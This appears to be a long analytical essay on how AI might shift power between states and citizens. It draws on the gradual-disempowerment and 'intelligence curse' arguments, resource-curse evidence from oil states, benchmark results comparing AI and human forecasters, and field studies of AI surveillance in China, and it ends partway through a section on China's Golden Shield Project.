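Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Workers can strike or hide their income, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can put off carrying out orders. A ruler therefore has to win their cooperation by offering wages, schools, fair courts or the vote, and people who are hard to replace can ask for more. If machines did the work, the fighting and the administration, people's refusal to cooperate would do the ruler little harm, so the ruler would have less reason to offer them anything.

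*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) bases its version of this argument partly on the work of the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. States built schools when they needed educated workers and extended political rights when they needed motivated armies. Kulveit and colleagues think these needs helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies over two generations.

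### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that once AI can do people's work, states and companies will lose their incentive to invest in people. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others. Drago and Laine say that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government funded by oil gets no extra revenue from a better school. They argue that a government would likewise have no reason to fund schools once AI can do people's work, though they accept the common objection that parents may well still want human teachers.

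Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in this respect. An oil state still needs people to run the wells, guard them and staff the ministries. It also has some reason to find other work for its population, because the oil will run out. AI could replace the guards and ministry staff too, and it would keep improving rather than run out. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil brings in about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. AI companies pay only part of the corporate taxes, so rich countries are still a long way from depending on them as Saudi Arabia depends on oil.

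Kulveit and colleagues make a broader claim, in which rulers may lose out too. They argue that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of these systems can function without human work and thought. They suspect that the second reason matters more and that people overlook it because it has never been absent. Competition alone would be enough for AI to erode this dependence gradually, without a sudden jump in ability or any AI system trying to seize power. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a state that kept people in charge of defence and economic planning would fall behind its rivals.

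Within the state, they expect AI to reduce the need for citizens' taxes, for human soldiers and police, and for human judgment in the law, which might become too complicated for people to use without AI. Losing influence in one area would make people lose it faster in others. For instance, AI companies could spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion, and so become richer still. At best, people would be comfortable but have little influence. At worst, they would be unable to afford land and energy that machines used more profitably.

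The two accounts differ on who ends up with power. Under the intelligence curse, a small group of people controls the machines, and everyone else depends on that group's goodwill. Under gradual disempowerment, even presidents and chief executives might hand one decision after another to AI because it decides faster and better. A state could then lead the world on every measure of power without any human deciding how to use that power.

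*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that technical progress will continue without interruption. If progress stopped once AI could do office work, soldiers, builders and electricians would keep their bargaining power and might even gain some, because governments could not replace them.

### What oil money did to governments

Researchers can test part of this argument on oil producers. A rentier state gets most of its income from a natural resource instead of from taxes on its people. If needing fewer taxpayers makes a ruler harder to remove, rulers of rentier states should be harder to remove than rulers who depend on taxes.

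Most of the evidence suggests that oil hinders democracy. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews the research and concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. It adds that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and also found a negative link between oil and democracy, though its strength varied with a country's region and institutions.

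But oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences might explain why they are less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied on oil or other minerals, eight tended to be less democratic when resource income was higher, 19 tended to be more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo also used a statistical model of 163 countries to account for each country's permanent features, and again found no resource curse.

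Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Many of the oil countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had done so further and faster. A country's own past cannot show what would have happened to it without oil. The long time span also hid a change in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies controlled most oil production outside the West and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated the contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

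The table shows the percentage chance of a transition to democracy in any one year. Oil producers are countries with more than $100 of oil income per head, and major producers have more than $500.

| Period | Oil producers | Countries below $100 | Major producers | Countries below $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.74 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 1.66 |
| 1981–2002 | 1.56 | 3.70 | 0.74 | 3.51 |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to a country's chance of becoming democratic. Over the following 22 years, assuming constant yearly rates of transition, a major oil producer would have had about a 15 percent chance of becoming democratic, compared with 54 percent for other countries.

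Andersen and Ross also found a negative effect in Haber and Menaldo's own model once they allowed oil's effect to change in the early 1980s. The effect is smaller than the table suggests. In a related model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowered a country's democracy score by 1 to 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on whether they placed the change in 1980 or 1984. They think nationalisation caused the change but say they cannot prove it without better data.

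Countries with declining oil production also provide evidence. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries from ten years before their peak in oil production per head to 20 years after it. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores were about 9 points out of 100 higher than the general trend among these producers would predict. For countries that peaked after 1980, the gap was about 13 points. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak, and pro-democracy protests and electoral competition both increased over the next six or seven years. This is roughly what one would expect if oil money had been keeping the opposition quiet. Even so, these countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

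Together, the studies are good evidence that an autocrat who controls a large income from outside the tax system is harder to remove. The evidence on democracies is much less clear. Some of the studies that Ross reviews find that oil makes democracies more stable, while others find no effect or one that depends on how rich the country is and how strong its institutions are.

Norway is the most encouraging case. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its citizens have benefited. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, warns that other countries may not be able to copy it. Before it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a competent civil service, little corruption and a critical press. Norway is also an incomplete test of the argument about AI, because most of its revenue still comes from sources other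 than oil and its government still needs Norwegians as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

Autocracies with similar resource incomes can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to how much a ruler fears being overthrown, and find that most Gulf monarchies built welfare states under threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could use automated policing to detect a revolt early and drones to defeat it.

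### Where AI differs from oil

Oil began to hinder democracy only after governments took the profits from foreign companies. AI income today goes mostly to private companies, as oil income did before the 1970s. A government that can only tax AI companies has less freedom than one that owns its oil wells, because it has to keep its largest taxpayers content. Some of the bargaining power that workers lose might therefore pass to AI companies.

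Oil states also sell most of their oil abroad, so they earn money even if their own people are destitute. AI companies need customers, many of which currently depend on household spending. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of American GDP and that workers receive about 60 percent of GDP as pay. If wages collapsed and nothing replaced them, many of the businesses that buy AI would lose their own customers. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks GDP could then shrink dramatically. Drago and Laine reply that companies and governments could trade land, energy, computing power and robots among themselves, and that much of the economy could eventually do without human consumers. That may be right in the long run, but in the early years a government that let its people become poor would damage its own tax base.

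AI also differs from oil in where the supply comes from. Oil states have oil in their own territory, although they may need foreign help to extract it. Most countries have to import the advanced chips that AI requires and replace them as better ones appear, and they often need a foreign company's models as well. A ruler who uses AI to reduce dependence on the country's workers could therefore become dependent on foreign suppliers. Carvalho warns that AI companies, located mainly in the United States and China, could launch "the equivalent of national strikes on countries" by cutting off critical applications.

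The comparison with oil probably understates what AI could do, because oil money can buy soldiers' loyalty but cannot replace the soldiers, who may still change sides. Studies of oil states therefore mainly provide evidence about what happens when a ruler needs fewer taxpayers. No government has yet been able to do without human soldiers and officials, so the most alarming part of the argument, that AI could replace them, has no direct precedent.

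### Power over citizens and power over other states

A ruler can become stronger against the population without the state becoming stronger against its rivals. Kuwait's ruling family had ample oil money in 1990, but Iraq occupied the country within days, and Kuwait needed a foreign coalition to drive the Iraqis out.

Until now, rulers who neglected their people have often left their countries weaker against foreign rivals. Education, reliable courts and free debate make people harder to control, but they also make a country richer and better at developing technology. Drago and Laine argue that competition between states has therefore tended to favour freedom, and that new technology can change this. In an example they take from research on ancient warfare, bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so small elites in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm much of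 the population, and power became less concentrated.

AI could work more like bronze. If machines made a country's strength independent of its population, as Carvalho expects, a ruler could close the universities and still keep up with other states. But this would work only for a state that had enough of its own chips, electricity and factories, or reliable suppliers. A poor dictatorship that rented a foreign surveillance system would control its citizens better without becoming stronger abroad. Voters could stay in charge of a democracy with a large AI industry even as it became much more powerful abroad.

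### When AI strengthens private groups

Drago and Laine expect AI to strengthen governments against their citizens. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, think AI could also leave governments too weak. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe freedom as a narrow corridor. A country stays in it while the state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. A state that becomes too strong is a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses society, while one that becomes too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that cannot keep order or protect people's rights.

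AI could produce despotism by making it easy to enforce every rule. In 2022 Tesla had to recall a version of its driving software because it rolled through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. Legislators wrote many laws expecting officials to overlook minor breaches, and those laws would become harsh if machines detected every breach.

But people outside government would have AI too. They could use it to set up financial arrangements and false identities that officials could not untangle, and billions of AI agents working for private users might generate more activity than any government agency could follow. Organisations built around thousands of such agents might also outperform government departments, which tend to adopt new tools slowly. Even good software adds little to state capacity if nobody uses its results. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which software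 identified fraudulent companies and inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the tax department had no clear procedure for acting on the findings.

Carvalho describes a third possibility, in which governments treat the largest AI companies as vital to national security and turn them into public-private partnerships. The state would then be strong, but citizens might find it hard to tell whether elected officials or company executives were in control.

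### Which states the comparison picks out

The Gulf monarchies fit the argument best. Their rulers control large incomes that do not come from taxing citizens, few institutions can force them to share power, and they are already putting oil money into data centres. But because they need little tax from citizens, AI might change their position at home less than people expect. Foreigners do much of the work in these countries, so automation would at first replace migrants more than citizens.

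AI could replace oil as a source of income for the Gulf's rulers. Andersen and colleagues' results suggest that falling oil income would put them under pressure to open up politically. Saudi Arabia's effort to diversify its economy has already coincided with reforms in its treatment of women. Income from AI that required few workers could remove much of that pressure. This is plausible, but it assumes that the monarchies can earn large profits from AI while importing the chips. It also implies that AI would do more to keep their governments in power than to raise their rank among states.

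China's rulers have more to gain because they depend on vast numbers of workers, officials and soldiers and have their own AI industry. Automation could strengthen them at home and abroad. The evidence from oil is a weaker guide here, because most rentier states are small or middle-sized exporters of raw materials and none has an industrial economy like China's. It is weaker still for the United States, which receives far more AI income than any Gulf state but is a long-established democracy where private companies own the technology. The oil studies do not show that such a country would become authoritarian, and they provide almost no evidence about which states would gain power over others.

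## Tests of AI forecasting and what better forecasts give a state

Better forecasts would mainly help a state use its resources more effectively. AI forecasters already exist, unlike a fully automated workforce, which economists can only model. Researchers have compared AI forecasters with the best human forecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knew.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters in these tests answer with probabilities. The standard measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened:

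$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

Suppose two forecasters are asked whether a ceasefire will last until June and whether a president will resign by then. The ceasefire lasts, and the president does not resign. The cautious forecaster gave the ceasefire an 80 percent chance of lasting and the resignation a 30 percent chance. The errors are 0.2 and 0.3, so the score is (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065. The bolder forecaster gave 95 percent and 70 percent, and scores (0.0025 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.246. The bolder forecaster was closer on the ceasefire, but squaring the errors means the large one on the resignation adds far more to the score. Answering 50 percent to both questions would have scored 0.25, which is only slightly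 worse.

ForecastBench, the main public test, converts this into an index from 0 to 100 with the formula $100(1-\sqrt{B})$. A perfect forecaster scores 100, one who answers 50 percent to every question scores 50, and the cautious forecaster above scores about 75. ForecastBench also adjusts scores for question difficulty, because entrants do not all answer the same questions.

### From 2024 to late 2026

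The human standard for forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He collected experts' predictions about politics and economics from the 1980s onwards and found that the experts barely beat random guessing (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He later identified a small group who did much better and called them superforecasters.

When ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting, began in 2024, superforecasters beat the best AI model by a margin too large to put down to chance. The median member of the public also beat every model. Some researchers still announced that AI had caught up with human forecasters, usually after testing it on questions whose outcomes were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting website Metaculus, explains that such tests mislead because a model searching the web for old news can find articles written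 after the event. In one such test of 177 questions, AI scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better), but the result was not repeated on other questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that by October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and the median member of the public had dropped from second place to 22nd. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, expected AI to match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, a little earlier than that, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer distinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each and combines the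 answers of several models. In October, Harford gave the scores on the ForecastBench index as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning.

The superforecasters in this comparison answered their questions in July 2024, and AI systems have been answering different ones since. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the forecasters also had too many questions and too little time, and could not work in teams, which is how they do best. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

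Metaculus avoids the problem by giving both sides the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, it ran a tournament for 173 AI bots, 62 of its own and 111 from outside developers, with 297 questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. It compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters ("Pros") on 99 of the questions. The score depends on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. Zero is a tie, and −20 means the Pros gave the actual outcomes roughly a fifth more probability than the bots did.

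| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Pros clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Only the best bots perform this well, since a team of all 274 entrants scored −12.

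Small tournaments are weaker evidence. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a noticeably worse forecaster beats a perfect one in 24 percent of 50-question tournaments. The Metaculus Cup, which people and bots enter together, has about 50 questions. Bots held five of its top ten places in August 2026, including first, but that alone would not show that they forecast better than people.

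The best AI systems and the best people therefore forecast about equally well at the end of 2026. Whether AI will pull ahead is disputed. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, predict that it won't pull far ahead on geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be and trained people are already close to that limit. The results so far fit this prediction, but they would also fit a steady improvement that happened to reach the human level this year.

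### AI against market prices

Governments can already consult prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from these markets and similar websites, and entrants can see an earlier price when they answer. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price. None did demonstrably better after adjusting for the number of entries, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

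ForecastBench also tests basic models that cannot search the news. On market questions, they scored 51.5 when they were not shown the market price and 68.1 when they were. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a more elaborate system that did slightly worse than the market on 1,610 questions. The average of its forecasts and the market's was more accurate than the market alone, so the system must have used information that traders had missed. For a government, the gain is still small on any question with a busy market. AI forecasts matter more for the thousands of questions nobody is betting on, such as whether a particular provincial governor will keep office.

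### What the tests leave out

Rare events hardly affect the scores. If one of 100 countries has a coup this year, a forecaster who gives every country a zero percent chance scores 0.0100, and one who gives every country a 1 percent chance scores 0.0099. The scores are nearly equal, although the first forecaster would have told a government that it need not prepare for coups at all. By Dominus's count, half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of zero or 100, so the score depends heavily on questions that were nearly settled.

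Most long-range forecasts have not yet been scored. ForecastBench asks about events up to ten years away, but Good Judgment points out that the questions resolved so far are mainly short-range. A state trying to predict which country will lead in AI would also be relying on forecasters whose record on AI is poor. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems in 2026, and that AI then solved one.

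Governments also want to know what would happen if they acted, such as whether sanctions would make a rival back down. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. The institute's experts think AI has improved since then but still trails superforecasters. They are now testing it on a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference that makes.

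No public test gives AI access to secret files, and most of the questions are about things like Tesla's deliveries, where nobody has a reason to deceive the forecaster. Armies do plan deceptions, as Egypt did before it attacked Israel in October 1973. It held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final build-up for another exercise. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) lists as a strength of AI that it can base almost every part of a forecast on how often things have happened before. That method is normally sound, but Egypt exploited Israel's reliance on it.

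### Intelligence and warning

AI's clearest advantage for an intelligence service is that it can cover far more questions. RAND's forecasting initiative has questions about many regions, and its co-director, Anthony Vassalo, said people would need months to produce even a first set of forecasts for them (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes*, 2025). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says AI can do a week's research in half an hour. Preseen's system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel.

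AI forecasting is also cheap. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI forecast that took five minutes and cost $8, while human superforecasters can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars for a single question. At $8 per forecast, a foreign ministry could forecast 10,000 questions every week for about $4 million a year.

A warning is valuable when it changes a decision. Suppose that reinforcing a border costs $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if an attack came. The government should then reinforce the border if the chance of attack is above 5 percent. A forecast that rises from 3 to 8 percent should change its decision, but a rise from 30 to 40 percent should not, because it should already have acted. Many of the most useful warnings therefore involve small probabilities, for which the tests provide the least information about AI's skill.

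Leaders also have to believe the warning. The United States told its allies in the winter of 2021–22 that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and several European governments doubted it until the invasion began. A probability given without reasons might persuade them even less. De Neufville argues that decision makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less likely. Harford adds that much of the benefit of planning for different futures comes from experts and officials thinking them through together. A ministry that buys forecasts and skips these discussions could make worse decisions even if the forecasts are more accurate.

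### Bargaining and war

Forecasts could also affect whether states fight. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), one of the best-known accounts of why wars happen, starts from the fact that war destroys things that both sides value. Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100. A would win a war with a probability of $p$ percent, and fighting would cost the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$. Both then prefer a peaceful settlement that gives A a share $x$, as long as

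$$p-c_A \le x \le p+c_B$$

Since states always lose something by fighting, a settlement of this kind always exists if the territory can be divided. Fearon asks why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is private information. Each state knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate both.

If $p = 60$ and $c_A = 10$, war is worth 50 to A. A thinks B is equally likely to be determined, with a cost of war of 5, or reluctant, with a cost of 35. A determined B would give up to 65 to avoid war, and a reluctant B up to 95. If A demands 65, it is certain to get 65. If A demands 95, only a reluctant B agrees, so A gets 95 half of the time and goes to war the other half, for an average of 72.5. A therefore does better to demand 95, and war breaks out half of the time.

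If A can forecast B's response perfectly, it demands 65 from a determined B and 95 from a reluctant one, an average of 80, and there is no war. B keeps 35 if it is determined and 5 if it is reluctant, exactly what it got before after subtracting the costs of war. Better forecasting has made both peace and A's bargaining position more secure, and A gets the whole benefit.

B would try to mislead the forecaster, because if it is reluctant but appears determined, it keeps 35 instead of 5. It could stage exercises, plant stories in newspapers that the model reads or place bets to move market prices. An AI that checks thousands of sources may be harder to fool than an overworked analyst, but B could buy the same model and experiment until it learned which signals changed the forecast. Better forecasts would then encourage B to bluff if A trusted the model too much. If A suspected a bluff and ignored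 the model, it would again be gambling on 95.

A forecast that both sides trusted might prevent wars that arise from overconfidence. Suppose states A and B are disputing something worth 100 to each, and war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. A puts its chance of winning at 75 percent, while B puts A's chance at 45. A will not accept less than 65 and B will not give up more than 55, so they cannot agree. If both accepted an estimate of 60 percent, any settlement that gave A between 50 and 70 would be possible. This works if the two states have read the same public facts differently, but not if A is confident because of a secret weapon. A model trained on public data would not take the weapon into account, and A might lose its advantage by revealing it.

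Some accurate forecasts could make war more likely. Fearon's account also covers states that cannot make believable promises about the future. If both sides expect state A to become far stronger, state B may attack while it still has a chance, because A could later break any promise of a generous settlement. A state might be tempted to do this if it expected a future like the one in Sytsma's simulations, where followers rarely stopped an intelligence explosion once they had fallen well behind.

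### Economic planning

Economists argued for much of the twentieth century about whether a government could plan an economy without markets. Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, proposed in the 1930s that a planning board set prices by trial and error, raising them for goods that ran short and lowering them for goods that piled up. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the board could never collect the facts it needed, such as which machines stood idle or which customers would accept a substitute. Those facts are scattered among millions of people, and market prices let those people act on them without reporting to anyone. Lange wrote in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) that a computer could solve the board's equations in less than a second.

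Daniels and Chang suggest that AI lowers the cost of state intervention, which revives Lange's side of the argument. AI can help officials and investors forecast an economy. *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a machine-learning model at the bank had an average error of 0.22 percentage points in its forecasts of quarterly GDP, against 0.21 for the bank's economists. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) compared an AI system's estimates of company profits with those of Wall Street analysts, and the AI's estimates were more accurate 40 times out of 50.

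But these forecasts are about a market economy, and they draw on prices, accounts and trading that a planner who abolished markets would no longer have. Hayek's objection therefore still applies, although it is weaker than in 1945 because phones, payment systems and sensors now record much of what people once kept in their heads.

Planners would also need accurate data. Soviet factory managers hid how much their plants could produce because planners raised targets after a good year. Satellite images and electricity records would make an idle factory harder to hide today, but managers could learn to leave the power on. People change what they report once a government uses it to decide what they get, much as officials send false good news to autocrats.

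Even with perfect data, a forecast does not determine what a country should want. It might show that a new tax would pay for ten hospitals and close two shipyards, but citizens and ministers would still disagree about whether that was a good exchange. Planning also depends on knowing the effects of policies that nobody has tried, which are harder for AI to predict than next quarter's growth. States are more likely to gain from using AI for narrower tasks, such as noticing a shortage early or deciding how much grain and fuel to store, which governments can do without replacing the market.

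### Secret data, open debate or a subscription

Daniels and Chang think AI's need for data may favour authoritarian states, which already keep extensive records on their people. Such records could help a ruler to predict protests, but they are little help in predicting what a foreign government will do. The best bots in the forecasting tests work from public sources, so the tests do not show that secret data are necessary for good geopolitical forecasts. In 2013 the columnist David Ignatius reported that superforecasters in an American intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, using public information, had been about 30 percent more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret files. Secret information surely matters more for some questions, such as whether an army has received orders to attack. A state that could give a strong model both public and secret information should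 forecast better than one with either alone, much as combining AI forecasts with market prices improves accuracy.

Forecasters need reliable statistics, a critical press and markets where people lose money for being wrong, and open societies produce more of all three. Their officials also risk less when they bring a leader bad news. But rival states can read the same statistics and newspapers. An analyst using a model in Beijing can learn a great deal about American politics from public sources, while one in Washington would find much less about arguments inside the Chinese leadership.

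For now, almost any state can buy good forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the best-performing bots in a 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 a question, and that some in the top ten took less than 40 hours to build. Alexander estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. A small state with little or no intelligence service may therefore gain more than a superpower that could already afford thousands of analysts.

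A government that buys forecasts from a foreign company risks revealing what it fears and what it is planning, because the company, or the state where it is based, might see the government's questions. Sending secret files as well would be reckless. A state can avoid these risks by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. In an experiment that the Metaculus review describes, the company Mantic trained an open-weight model to forecast about as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The largest advantage in forecasting may therefore go to states that have good secret intelligence and the chips to analyse it at home.

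## Field studies of AI surveillance

Watching a population closely used to take an enormous workforce. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers, together more than 1.5 percent of the population. China would need over 20 million people to match that share. Paying such a workforce is expensive, and it causes other problems. Xu (2020) points out in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that human spying damages trust and economic growth, and that a large secret service can threaten the ruler who built it.

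AI reduces the labour needed to watch each person. One facial-recognition system can compare every face in a railway station with a list of wanted people, which would otherwise take dozens of officers with photographs. Digital surveillance may also cause less resentment than in-person surveillance. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports an experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged people from taking part in civic life, but digital surveillance did less harm to their trust in each other and to the regime's legitimacy.

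### What language models add

Cameras and databases mostly record where people go and whom they meet. Older software was much worse at working out what people meant because it searched for keywords, and Chinese internet users learned to get round it with puns and allusions. A language model can read a whole conversation, recognise many of the allusions and summarise the conversation for an officer.

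Suppose that everyone in a country writes 2,000 words of messages a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs eight minutes for each person's messages and can cover 60 people in an eight-hour day. The state would need about 1.7 percent of the population as readers, close to the Stasi's share. A language model would process about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per person per year. At ten cents per million tokens, a plausible price for a small model, reading everything that 1.4 billion people wrote would cost about $140 million a year. The state would still have to obtain the messages and send someone to act on what it learned.

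Governments and their suppliers are already building AI tools for surveillance and censorship. In March 2025, the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that would flag sensitive posts. One example was an old saying about monkeys scattering when the tree falls, which can refer to what happens when a powerful person loses office. A keyword filter would be unlikely to catch it. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts whose users wanted ChatGPT's help with the code and sales material for a monitoring tool. The users said the tool would send reports on protests in the West to Chinese security services. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that three of China's largest social media platforms, WeChat, Weibo and Douyin, use AI to scan text, photos and videos in real time so they can suppress material early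 instead of deleting it later.

These cases are evidence of what governments want, but not of how well the tools work. Researchers have measured results only for older systems.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied purchases of facial recognition by Chinese police and other security agencies in *AI-tocracy*. They searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched the relevant ones with 9,267 incidents of unrest that news media reported between 2014 and 2020. One police contract in Heilongjiang province required a system to cover at least 30 million people.

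Security agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest. The study found that about 18 more incidents in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) in one quarter led to a little less than one extra contract in the next quarter. That is an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much something varies) in unrest and about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm can affect whether a protest happens nearby too, and the police have no influence over thunderstorms. An algorithm picked out the combinations of weather and unrest elsewhere that best predicted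 local unrest. The researchers then tested whether the same conditions led to less unrest in prefectures whose police already had more AI. In simplified form, their equation is

$$U_{it}=\beta_1 A_{i,t-1}+\beta_2 W_{it}+\beta_3\,(W_{it}\times A_{i,t-1})+\gamma_i+\alpha_t$$

Here $U$ is unrest in prefecture $i$ in quarter $t$, $W$ is how favourable the weather was to unrest, and $A$ is the amount of AI that security agencies had bought by the previous quarter. The last two terms account for permanent differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes over time. The estimates of $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are 0.92 and −0.23. So weather that raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average amount of AI raises it by 0.69, a quarter less, where the police have one standard deviation more AI. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought high-resolution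 cameras, but cameras alone made no detectable difference.

Although the weather is random, the purchases are not, so prefectures with more police AI might have had less unrest for other reasons, such as better local government. If so, AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies should show a similar effect. It showed no clear one, which makes the result more believable. The result is still imprecise, since the main estimate is borderline statistically significant by the usual standard.

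Police forces also hired fewer officers in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is the best evidence that AI saves labour in surveillance as well as in office work.

The firms gained too. After winning its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm released about ten more software products over two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About five of these were for commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. One reason is probably data, since the police give contractors video of faces, which the firms can use to train other products. In *Artificial Intelligence and Governments*, Beraja reports that a firm with a police contract in an area with many advanced cameras released about two more commercial products over three years than a firm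 with a contract in an area with few.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can reinforce each other. They don't claim that China is stable mainly because of AI, or that it has an AI industry mainly because of repression, and they acknowledge that most of the new products were small advances. Street video is much more useful for recognising faces than for training a language model, so the finding may not extend to today's most capable AI.

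### Digital surveillance and political prisoners

Xu asks how governments use information from surveillance. An autocrat who cannot tell committed opponents from discontented people has to keep the discontented content, for instance with welfare and public services. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, the autocrat can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. This fits the history of the Gulf monarchies, which built welfare states when they feared revolt.

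Xu tested the idea on about 3,000 Chinese counties, using the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that reached different places at different times. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on a blacklist booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras. Most of the system was ordinary computing, and facial recognition arrived late in the period.

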